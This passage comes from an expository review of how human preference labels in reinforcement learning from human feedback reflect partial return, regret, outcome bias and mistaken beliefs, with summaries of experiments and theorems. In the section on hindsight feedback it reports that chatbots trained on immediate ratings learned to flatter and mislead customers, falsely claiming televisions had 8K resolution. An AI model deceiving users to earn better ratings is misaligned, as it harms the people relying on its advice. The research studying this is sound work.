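The training experiment used a method that developers could adopt. People in the partial-return group learned to calculate the "score so far", and those in the regret group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. They practised on three sets of six pairs, and after the first set they received a worked example and feedback on their answers. The researchers also warned each group against using the other standard, for example by telling the regret group not to choose a path merely because its score so far was higher.

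Training brought the labels significantly closer to both target models, but the researchers also asked the trained groups a different question. They asked those groups which path had the highest score so far or the highest possible final score, and asked the control group which path they preferred. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of naming the quantity in the question.

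The regret group was taught to compare segments by the biggest possible final score, which is not quite the same as judging decisions. That score ranks segments in the same order as regret only because the task involves no chance and both segments start on the same square. In a task with chance, people taught the same way would learn to judge the change in expected return, which includes the effects of luck.

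People trained on partial return gave labels that fitted the partial-return model better than the control group's did, but the rewards learned from their labels were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the choice of segments. Learning from partial-return labels requires comparisons in which one van finishes early, and the random drives in this experiment included few. When the researchers added 50 computer-generated labels for such pairs, near-optimal policies became more common. Labels can therefore fit the assumed model better and still be less useful for training if the pairs lack the right information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards, but they mark this case as a failure in their summary of results.

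#### Carrying the training over to a new task

Developers who don't know a task's reward function can still train people on another task whose reward function they do know. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery task and then had them label a task in which a spaceship travels to Earth through asteroid fields and past gold nuggets. The new task had different rewards, and the researchers taught them to everyone before labelling began.

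The partial-return training carried over, and agreement with that model reached 86%, the highest in any of the experiments. The regret training had no measurable effect on the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules. The regret group rated the difficulty of focusing at 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. The regret group also rated their ability to calculate the quantity lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0.

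There was also less room for improvement, since 73% of the control group's labels already agreed with regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose teaching people to judge regret by intuition, because untrained people already seem to do so without much effort.

The regret training led to better learned rewards in the new task, even though the labels were no closer to the regret model. Something other than closeness to the model must have caused this improvement, possibly chance, since so few people took part. This result is a reason to be cautious about the other entries in the last column of the table.

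#### Changing the question

Changing the question is the easiest way to steer people's judgments. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers proposed candidates for the two steering questions and voted on them. One rejected question was about which path an expert would be more likely to take.

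Asking people about immediate outcomes raised their labels' agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points. People still considered the future, however, and the change in state value appeared to influence their labels. Asking about decision-making made no significant difference.

The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited, mostly for not understanding the task well enough. They stopped at nine people per group because they could not find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the checks before the participant pool might have changed.

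### A delivery task with chance

Only the last experiment in the table can separate regret from change in expected return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels with randomly chosen exits to the delivery map. Using a tunnel carries no extra penalty. Entering one is a good decision far from the destination, because it may save many moves, but a bad one close to the destination, because the van will probably end up further away. On the study's map, entering either of the two leftmost tunnels was right, and entering either of the two rightmost was a mistake.

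The researchers assigned ten people to each of three groups. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the regret group answered the question about better decision-making. The third group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this wording would make people consider both the points earned in the clip and where the van ended up, both of which count toward the change in expected return.

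Neither steering question significantly moved the labels towards its target. The question about decision-making slightly reduced the loss under the regret model (p = 0.41), but agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%. Its labels led to better learned rewards than the control question's labels when the sets were larger, but to similar or worse ones when the sets were smaller. The "start with" question raised agreement with change in expected return by less than two points, although the learned rewards improved. It also moved the labels significantly closer to regret, which nobody intended. One unexpected result among so many comparisons is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers cannot reliably predict how people will interpret a question.

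The control group's labels are the best available evidence of how people judge luck in this task when nobody steers them. The labels agreed with change in expected return 67.8% of the time and with regret 65.9% of the time. Ten people labelled 50 pairs each, giving at most 500 labels, so the gap is fewer than ten labels. That is too few to show which model describes people better, especially with only ten people labelling.

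The overall percentages also understate any real difference between the models, because they include pairs without a tunnel, which can't separate the two. The clearest test would show the same decision with different luck. Two vans would enter the same tunnel from the same square, and one would come out beside the destination and the other far away.

### Outcome bias

Psychologists have studied this kind of comparison since the 1980s, using written stories instead of video clips. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people descriptions of decisions, the odds at the time, and the results. They tested whether people rated the same decision differently depending on how it turned out.

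In one experiment, 20 students rated the decisions in 15 medical cases from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The instructions reminded them to evaluate the decision itself and the quality of thinking behind it. For example, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

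The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher on average. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons, the unsuccessful version higher in 9%, and the two equally in 46%. The regret model predicts equal ratings in every comparison. Many students said they had remembered their rating of the earlier version and repeated it, so the experiment may understate the effect.

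In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart-surgery part of the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants had to answer questions about the risk and the result correctly before they could continue. Their evaluations after success and after failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count. Baron and Hershey had also found that the participants they asked rejected using outcomes in principle but used them anyway. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists the 2023 study as the only replication of the 1988 paper and records it as successful.

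Other researchers have found the same tendency in other kinds of judgement, including judgements of ethics, and Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, call it pervasive. Their experiments concern decisions whose results are still unknown. They found that people were more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances were already high, though they had expected the opposite. They suggest that people evaluate a decision by the outcome they expect. If so, labellers may not judge the decision alone even when a clip is cut before the result appears. Under the regret model, raising the chance of a prize from 10% to 20% is worth as much as raising it from 80% to 90%.

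This research suggests that asking about "better decision-making" may have had a weak effect because people can accept that the question is about the decision and still let the result affect their answer. The tunnel experiment is too small to confirm this, and its participants may instead have found it hard to tell when a tunnel was worth entering.

Preferring a lucky result is outcome bias only if the question was about the quality of the decisions. Someone asked "Which path do you prefer?" has not been told to ignore luck, so preferring the van that ended up beside the destination is not a mistake.

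Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can also be legitimate evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. They ruled this out by stating the odds, but labellers often lack such information. A labeller who watches an unfamiliar robot fall on a slope may conclude that the route was risky and mark the robot down for a poor decision. A labeller who cares only about the fall would give the same label, so the label alone is not enough to tell which standard a labeller used.

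Side-by-side comparison might reduce the bias when two clips show the same decision, because labellers can see that only the result differs. The students who remembered their earlier ratings had a similar advantage. But most pairs of clips show different decisions with different results, so labellers can't tell from the clips how much of the difference in results is due to luck.

### The alternatives people imagine

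A labeller who judges regret usually has to imagine the best alternative, because the clip does not show it. Psychologists call this counterfactual thinking.

People may judge a decision against what seems normal rather than against the best available action. According to Kahneman and Miller's norm theory (1986), people use the information available to them to construct a sense of what would have been normal. Aiyer and colleagues used this theory to explain how a result might change the standard for judging a decision. If an operation fails, the decision to operate may seem unusual and refusing the operation may seem normal. They asked participants whether most people in the same situation would have gone ahead with the operation, and the answers differed between the success and failure versions, although the odds were the same.

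The regret model does not allow for this, because its standard stays the same whatever happens next. If labellers work out the standard after seeing the result, the same action can fall short by different amounts in different clips. A learning system that assumes regret would then have to attribute the difference to rewards that do not exist or to random error.

People can also learn about alternatives from the comparison itself. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with monetary gambles, people rated the thinking behind a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. When two clips start in the same state, each shows how an alternative to the other turned out. If one clip shows a safe action and the other a gamble, people may judge the safe action wise when the gamble loses and timid when it wins, but the regret model gives it the same score in both cases.

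Counterfactual thinking may also help explain why participants in the first delivery study gave the starting position only half the expected weight. The value of the start state depends on the best route from there, which the van may never have taken. The van's final position is visible at the end of the clip, and a labeller only has to imagine it driving on from there. Knox and colleagues did not test this explanation, and participants may simply have paid more attention to the last thing they saw.

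### Do instructions change values or only their expression?

Developers collect preferences to learn what people want. One objection to steering labellers is that a developer who tells them how to answer may learn only what the developer taught them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change how people turn their reward function into a label, not the reward function itself. In the lottery example, a person can say that winning is better than losing and also that buying the ticket was a bad decision. Whether the question is about results or decisions affects which judgement the person gives, but not how much they value money. The researchers also suggest collecting both kinds of label, because together they contain more information than either alone.

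The survey answers from the training experiments support this distinction. People trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at an average of 4.2 out of 7, while those trained on regret averaged 6.3. In the spaceship task, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6. The partial-return groups followed a rule they only partly agreed with, which suggests the training changed their answers more than their opinions. The higher ratings for regret also suggest that it is closer to how people think they should judge, at least when nothing happens by chance.

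A related objection is that the training may have taught people the rewards more thoroughly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they had already excluded people who did not understand the task. They also argue that a group with a better understanding of the rewards should give labels that fit every model better, whereas each group's labels were the best fit only for the model the group was steered towards. They accept that some of the effect could still come from better understanding. That possibility should be taken seriously because, in the first training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only one of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate the best possible final score may have helped the regret group understand both the task and the regret model.

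The experiments cannot settle the objection for real values, because the researchers supplied the values that participants used. They gave participants a list of prices for roads, coins and sheep, which stayed the same whatever question the participants answered. A person comparing two replies to a question about politics or medicine has no such list, so there is no known reward function against which to check whether an instruction changed the person's values or only how they expressed them.

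Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that many labels do not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on decades of behavioural research showing that people give answers without holding opinions, construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context, and interpret identical questions differently. They say these problems are common for the value judgements that matter most in AI alignment. If a labeller forms a preference only while answering, the wording of the question helps create it, and it becomes hard to distinguish changing a value from changing how it is expressed.

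This argument applies to neutral questions too. Labellers asked "Which path do you prefer?" must choose whether to judge the result or the decision, and they may choose differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. They conclude that labels are better understood as answers to a survey than as direct observations of stable preferences. On that view, a developer who gives no instructions still influences the labels, but knows less about which question people were answering.

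## What labellers expect to happen after the behaviour they see

Most segments stop before the task is over, so labellers have to guess the rest. Two people who want the same thing and answer the same question can still give opposite labels because they expect different things to happen next. Regret and change in expected return, as defined so far, don't account for this difference because both use optimal values, which assume that the labeller knows how the world works and expects the agent to behave as well as possible.

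### Mistaken beliefs about the world

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) illustrate the problem with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the robot stands on the second square of a row of eight, the treasure is on the eighth, and the robot loses one point for every move. In one segment the robot takes one step left, and in the other it takes two steps right. One labeller believes the row has a wall at each end, while another believes it wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the eighth square.

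Their model scores a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the labeller's own estimate of the reward still to come:

$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

The $V$ has no star because it doesn't have to be the optimal value, or even a realistic one.

| Segment | Partial return | Bootstrapped return if the labeller believes in walls | Bootstrapped return if the labeller believes the row wraps |
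|---|---|---|---|
| One step left | −1 | −1 − 7 = −8 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Two steps right | −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 | −2 − 4 = −6 |

Under the logistic formula, the first labeller prefers the steps to the right with probability 0.88, and the second prefers the step to the left with probability 0.98. Both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, and they disagree only about the shape of the row.

Now suppose that the row really has walls, and that the labeller who believes it wraps around judges behaviour by its regret. This labeller thinks going left is the best action from either of the first two squares, and so gives it zero regret, even though going left from the first square only pushes the robot against the wall. If a learning system is built with the wall in its model, and on the assumption that the labeller knows about it too, it can fit these labels only by assigning a high reward to the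 left end. A robot trained on that reward goes to the left end and keeps pushing against the wall.

If the labeller judges bootstrapped return, the false belief affects only $V$. The system learns that this labeller places a high value on the first square, but also that every move loses a point. It can separate the two because rewards count at every step, while $V$ counts once, at the end. For example, if the robot pushes against the wall once in one segment and twice in another, both segments end on the first square, so $V$ cancels and the labeller prefers the segment that loses one point instead of two. A labeller who judged regret would find nothing wrong with either segment.

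In the bootstrapped return model, the labeller scores what happens in the segment and relies on beliefs only for what comes afterwards. In the regret model, the labeller also relies on beliefs to judge the actions in the segment, even when the segment shows that those actions did not work.

#### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this result from two axioms. The first is that the labeller compares complete futures, including uncertain ones, by their expected total reward under some reward function, and prefers the one with the higher total. The second is that the labeller imagines how each segment will continue, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the complete future it begins. The imagined continuation can be wrong about both the world and the agent, but it must settle into the same long-run pattern wherever the segment ends.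 A labeller who thinks that some segments lead to permanent success and others to permanent failure violates this condition.

The theorem shows that if the axioms hold, some reward function and some value function together give bootstrapped returns that rank segments as the labeller does. It also shows that the reward function in any such pair ranks complete futures as the labeller does. The second result matters more in practice, because a system can find a pair that fits the labels but can't determine whether it is the pair the labeller had in mind.

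In the proof, the labeller's beliefs affect the recovered reward only by determining the average reward per step in the imagined future, which is subtracted from the reward of every step. Subtracting the same number everywhere doesn't change the ranking of futures that never end. It could change the ranking in a task that can end, because the number would be subtracted more times from longer attempts.

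Labellers who ignore the future altogether violate the second axiom as stated. Marklund and Van Roy account for them by adding a fictitious state where the reward is always zero and assuming that these labellers imagine every segment continuing there.

The researchers also tested the method on two simulated labellers who watched a robot on a five-by-five grid and wanted it to reach the top right corner and stay there. One labeller believed that the grid wrapped around and therefore placed a high value on every corner. The segments were three squares long, and the labels came from the bootstrapped-return formula. The system recovered the same reward function from both labellers, but bringing the typical error down to a tenth of the range of the rewards took about 15,000 labels from each, which is a lot for such a small grid. Learning slowed further when the researchers multiplied one labeller's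 value estimates by two, four or eight, because differences in expected reward then outweighed differences in actual reward. Showing only pairs that ended on the same square made learning faster, because the value estimates cancelled out.

In the model, the labeller's beliefs stay fixed, although someone who watched the robot bump into a wall would probably stop believing that the grid wraps. Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension in which labellers are uncertain about the world and update their beliefs as they watch.

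#### If labellers judge something else

A developer doesn't know which quantity labellers judge, so it matters what happens when the developer assumes the wrong one. Marklund and Van Roy work out whether a system with unlimited labels would learn a reward function that matches the labeller's goals.

| What labellers judge | System assumes partial return | System assumes regret | System assumes bootstrapped return |
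|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs about the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs about the world | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

Assuming bootstrapped return is the safest choice in this table. It also works for partial-return labels, because the system can set $V$ to zero everywhere. A system that assumes partial return fails on bootstrapped-return labels because it learns expected reward as if it were reward.

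A system that assumes labels reflect regret can fail when they reflect partial return. In one two-state task, staying in the good state gives a slightly negative reward and leaving gives zero, but leaving leads to a bad state where every step gives a reward of -1. A labeller who counts only the reward in a one-step segment slightly prefers leaving. The system treats this preference as evidence that leaving is the better decision, and it trains an agent that leaves.

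The results for regret hold only if the system has an accurate model of how the world works, and the learned reward is guaranteed to rank policies correctly only in that world. Also, as the third row shows, assuming bootstrapped return does not recover people's goals if they judge decisions and are wrong about the world. This is a serious exception, because these are the labellers the model was meant to help.

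The delivery experiment suggests that people fall between the two models. Participants gave the van's starting position about half the weight that regret requires, whereas bootstrapped return gives it none. This estimate is rough because it used optimal values instead of what participants expected. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the start state to their model. The model would need this term to represent the relief of a labeller who expected the speeding car to crash and saw it escape.

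#### Mistakes about what has already happened

Labellers can also misread the segment itself. In an early experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes gave positive feedback because they believed the hand was grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such feedback as a judgement of what the labeller believed they saw, so that it would count in favour of grasping the ball.

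Lang and Forré treat a judgement as a sum over features of the behaviour, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. Each feature counts according to how strongly the labeller believes it is present and how much they care about it. If those beliefs are known, a system can work out how much the labeller cares about each feature, as long as the clips produce enough different combinations of beliefs. If labellers thought that every successful grasp was also a fast one, their feedback could not show which of the two they liked. The work is theoretical, and its main difficulty is that nobody has a list of what labellers believe. Lang and Forré suggest approximating these beliefs with the internal representations of large AI models.

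### Mistaken beliefs about the agent

A labeller who understands the world perfectly can still be wrong about what the agent will do in it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road further inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If the labeller prefers that road but the trained car sometimes swerves, the car will have learned from the label to drive where swerving is fatal.

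Their belief-based preference model replaces optimal behaviour in the regret model with the policy that the labeller imagines the agent will follow, $\pi_{\text{belief}}$:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)$$

The advantage now measures how much better or worse an action is than what the imagined agent would do on average. It can be positive, because the imagined agent may not choose the best action.

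They adapt the gamble that Knox and colleagues used so that the risk comes from the agent rather than from chance. The safe action yields 0. The risky action leads to a second choice, where one option wins a point and the other loses a point. A labeller who expects the agent to choose correctly 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained agent chooses correctly only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2, and a label favouring the safe action would have been better for the agent. A labeller who underestimates a capable agent makes the opposite mistake, steering it away from gambles it would usually win.

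#### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available segments. With unlimited, error-free labels and an agent that can learn any policy, labellers should assume optimal behaviour after each segment. With few labels or a limited agent, assuming worse behaviour may lead to a better policy. The researchers use the ideal as a theoretical reference point and do not propose calculating it.

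Let $\delta$ be the gap between the labeller's belief about the value of an action and the ideal belief. The expected return after training, $J$, then satisfies

$$J_{\text{actual}} \geq J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

In the worst case, the agent returns to the same state at every step and loses $\delta$ each time, so the discounted losses sum to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. If the labeller is wrong by two points, the loss is at most 20 points when $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 200 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the labeller is wrong about several actions, the largest error replaces $\delta$.

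A tighter version multiplies the error about each state by the share of discounted time that the agent spends there. In the first example, an agent that spends 5% of its time in the state would lose at most one point. Errors about rarely visited states therefore matter little, unless the labels lead the agent to visit those states more often.

The result holds for one-step segments, error-free labels, and a policy that stores a separate action for each state and follows every label. It doesn't cover neural networks, in which a label about one state can change behaviour in others. The proof also assumes that the ideal belief matches the true action values of the best trained policy. Otherwise, a belief could produce the right labels by a very narrow margin, and a tiny error could lead to a serious mistake.

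Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that each deducted 200. The agent took a random action with a fixed probability, which represented any limit on its abilities. Simulated labellers judged segments using an assumed probability of random actions, which was not always correct. The table shows the agent's average return after training.

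| Labeller assumes | Agent never acts randomly | 10% random actions | 30% random actions | 50% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random actions | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the highest return in three of the four columns. The exception is the agent with 10% random actions, which did better when labellers assumed it never acted randomly. At 30%, the correct belief had only a small advantage, and its 95% confidence interval slightly overlaps with that of the most optimistic belief. The experiment supports the claim that assuming perfect behaviour can hurt a clumsy agent, but it doesn't show that return falls steadily as beliefs become less accurate. For the agent with 50% random actions, assuming 10% was worse than assuming none.

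#### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real labels by showing people recordings from a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and safely overtaking a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other showed more cautious driving. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

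People who had watched the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who had watched the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the safe-drive group about 65% of the time. The control group did not differ significantly from either group.

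The researchers recruited 259 people and kept the 146 who strongly preferred the good driver, with extreme confidence, in two test pairs, one with a crash and one with a car running a red light. They then removed eight people at random to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence, because they regarded less confident answers as a sign of inattention. But participants saw the videos first, which may have changed which answers they felt confident about. If so, the groups' averages are based on different sets of clips, which could account for part of the difference between the groups.

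The crash video may also have reminded people that driving is dangerous, without changing their opinion of this particular car. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn, and used GPT-4 to rate how safe each answer made the car sound. The ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash. This makes it more likely that the video changed their beliefs about the car, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation. The researchers did not train a car on the labels, so we don't know whether the difference would have affected its driving.

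They recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations and showing them recordings of its current behaviour, updated as training goes on. The recordings should be a representative sample. A developer who hid the failures could use the same technique to get whatever labels they wanted.

### Options that labellers did not know about

Judging a choice also requires some idea of what else was possible. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a learning system is wrong about the options a person had. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

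The robot uses the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model, extended to a set of options $C$:

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

If the shopper saw only one pack, the probability of choosing it is 1 under every possible reward function, so the purchase is no evidence of what they like. The mistake comes entirely from the extra option in the robot's version of $C$.

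Freedman and colleagues tested different versions of this mistake in simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, while the robot assumed a different set. They measured how much less return the robot got than a robot that knew the true set. The median difference was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot often behaved the same way as one that knew the true set.

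The averages differed much more. When the best route was in both sets, the average loss was close to zero. When it was missing from the person's set, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's set included all the person's routes and more, and 2.06 if each set contained routes the other lacked. A few very large losses, including one of almost 25, account for most of the 2.06. In these cases the person had only poor routes available and chose the least bad, which could be the worst route in the robot's set. The robot then inferred that the person wanted long routes and plenty of lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since that makes this kind of reversal less likely.

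They also prove that some mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the person would choose the same route from either of two sets, and each set is as likely to be the person's as the robot's. Any harm from mistaking one set for the other is then offset by an equal benefit from the reverse mistake.

All these experiments used demonstrations. In a comparison, the labeller chooses between two segments, both of which the system has. But a labeller who judges regret also compares each segment with alternatives that the segment doesn't show. Suppose a van takes six moves to reach its destination and could have taken two through a shortcut that the labeller has never heard of. The labeller finds no fault with the drive. If the system assumes the labeller knew about the shortcut, it has to fit a reward under which missing the shortcut was no mistake, and it may learn a penalty of at least four points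 for using it.

### Language models and the benefit of hindsight

Developers usually treat a language model's response as a complete task, and under that assumption the preference models give the same result. But the value of advice often depends on what the user does with it. A labeller who rates a product recommendation right after reading it has to predict whether the product will be good, and the recommendation influences that prediction.

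*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares feedback based on such predictions with feedback given after a simulated outcome. In its main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The customer has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot can see which products meet it. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer. It talks to the chatbots of two shops, decides what to buy, and picks the shop with the better service.

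With immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the shops straight after the conversations. With partial hindsight, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each task. The customer's utility was 0 if it bought nothing and −1 if it bought a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

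Training on immediate feedback led the chatbot to please customers and mislead them. For instance, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In one version of the experiment with Llama-2-7B, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility was −0.71. Partial hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained Llama-3-8B chatbots, half with each version. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had found out whether the product met their requirement.

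| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for ordinary RLHF, because people gave the two chatbots almost the same rating straight after the conversation. Labels collected then would not have shown which one was misleading them.

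The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome separate from what the chatbot said. A chatbot can raise a customer's expectations by exaggerating, but that doesn't change whether the simulated television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no reason to distort its advice, because the errors don't depend on the advice. Utility was 0.12 when the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, and 0.18 when the larger model did.

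They also show that as the simulation gets longer, the labels approach those of someone who could see the whole future. If rewards vary by at most one point per step, stopping after $N$ steps can distort the difference between two options by up to $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this maximum is about 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

The shopping task suits the method unusually well because customers know with hindsight whether the product meets their requirement, which is also most of what the utility score measures. The training labels came from a language model, not from people, although its preferences matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios that the researchers checked. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended a suitable machine for $950 and did not mention another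 suitable one for $770. The feedback could not penalise the omission because its design kept customers from learning anything about products they hadn't bought, much as Zeelenberg's gamblers kept themselves from learning what the rejected option would have paid.

Labelling in hindsight also lets luck affect the labels again. Research on outcome bias suggests that labellers would rate an adviser lower after a loss, even if the adviser had honestly recommended a good gamble. Liang and colleagues remove luck by defining the hindsight value of a conversation as an average over possible outcomes, but a label based on one simulated outcome still depends on luck.

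*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a response by the expected quality of the whole conversation that follows. It estimates this by averaging over simulated conversations in which another language model plays the user for a few more turns. In reinforcement learning terms, the score is an action value for the model's current way of conversing. It combines task success, conversation length and a rating of how engaging the conversation is. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, training on this score raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%, compared with assistants trained without it.

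Looking ahead matters especially for clarifying questions, which help little until the user answers them. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that labellers who see only one response prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant. In their method, simulated users with different intentions answer the clarifying question, and the system ranks the question by how many of those users then get the answer they wanted. A direct answer that does equally well is ranked above the question.

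Across three small language models, this improved the accuracy of the final answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with training on the scores of an existing reward model that judged single responses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the new labels also used the correct answers to the questions, while the existing reward model had learned from general conversations.

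Real conversations can provide hindsight without simulation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as evidence about the previous response. If a user complains that they asked for only a yes or no, the method shows the language model that complaint and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its original response. It treats words that become less likely as mistakes. This works for faults that users notice during the conversation, but a shopper who doesn't yet know that a claim about a television is false may well thank the model.

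## What each kind of label can reveal about the underlying reward

Real labellers mix standards, misjudge the agent and overlook options. Even if they followed one preference model perfectly and gave unlimited labels, a system trained on those labels using the same model might still not learn the right behaviour, because two reward functions with different optimal behaviour can produce exactly the same labels.

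To define when a preference model is identifiable, Knox and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often, with labels drawn from the model. The system looks for a reward function and a discount factor that minimise the loss on this dataset. The model is identifiable if every solution has the same optimal policies as the labeller's own reward function and discount factor, in any task and for any segment length. The system doesn't have to recover the exact rewards, since doubling all of them, for example, leaves the best actions unchanged.

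### Why regret labels are enough

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The proof requires only that labellers choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal.

1. With unlimited labels, any reward function that minimises the loss reproduces the labellers' probabilities for every pair.
2. Those probabilities rank all segments from lowest regret to highest, so the true and learned reward functions give the same ranking.
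3. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is a best available one. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
4. The dataset contains every segment, so every optimal action appears in some segment at the top. An optimal policy is any policy that uses only these actions, so both reward functions have the same optimal policies.

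On the grid where each move loses a point, every one-step segment that moves closer to the goal has zero regret, so these segments tie for first place wherever they start. A system can identify the best moves from these ties even though all moves have the same reward. No value of partial return identifies the best moves in this way, because a bad choice where rewards are high can have a higher partial return than the best choice where rewards are low.

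### Where partial return falls short

#### Labels without errors

In the gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, lowering the prize to 9 makes the safe action the better choice. Labellers who judge partial return without error give the same labels for either prize, so even unlimited labels can't show whether the agent should gamble. Labellers who judge regret would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9. Judging change in expected return has the same problem as judging partial return, because it also counts luck.

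Knox and colleagues show that the same thing can happen without randomness. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly and lose 10 points, or take a two-step detour and lose 4 points at each step. The detour is better because it loses only 8 points in total. If each step lost 6 points, the direct exit would be better. But in both cases, a labeller who compares single steps by partial return prefers either step of the detour to the direct exit. Two-step segments would reveal the total loss from this detour, but not from a longer one. For any fixed segment length, there is a task where the labels don't determine the best action.

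#### A constant added to every step

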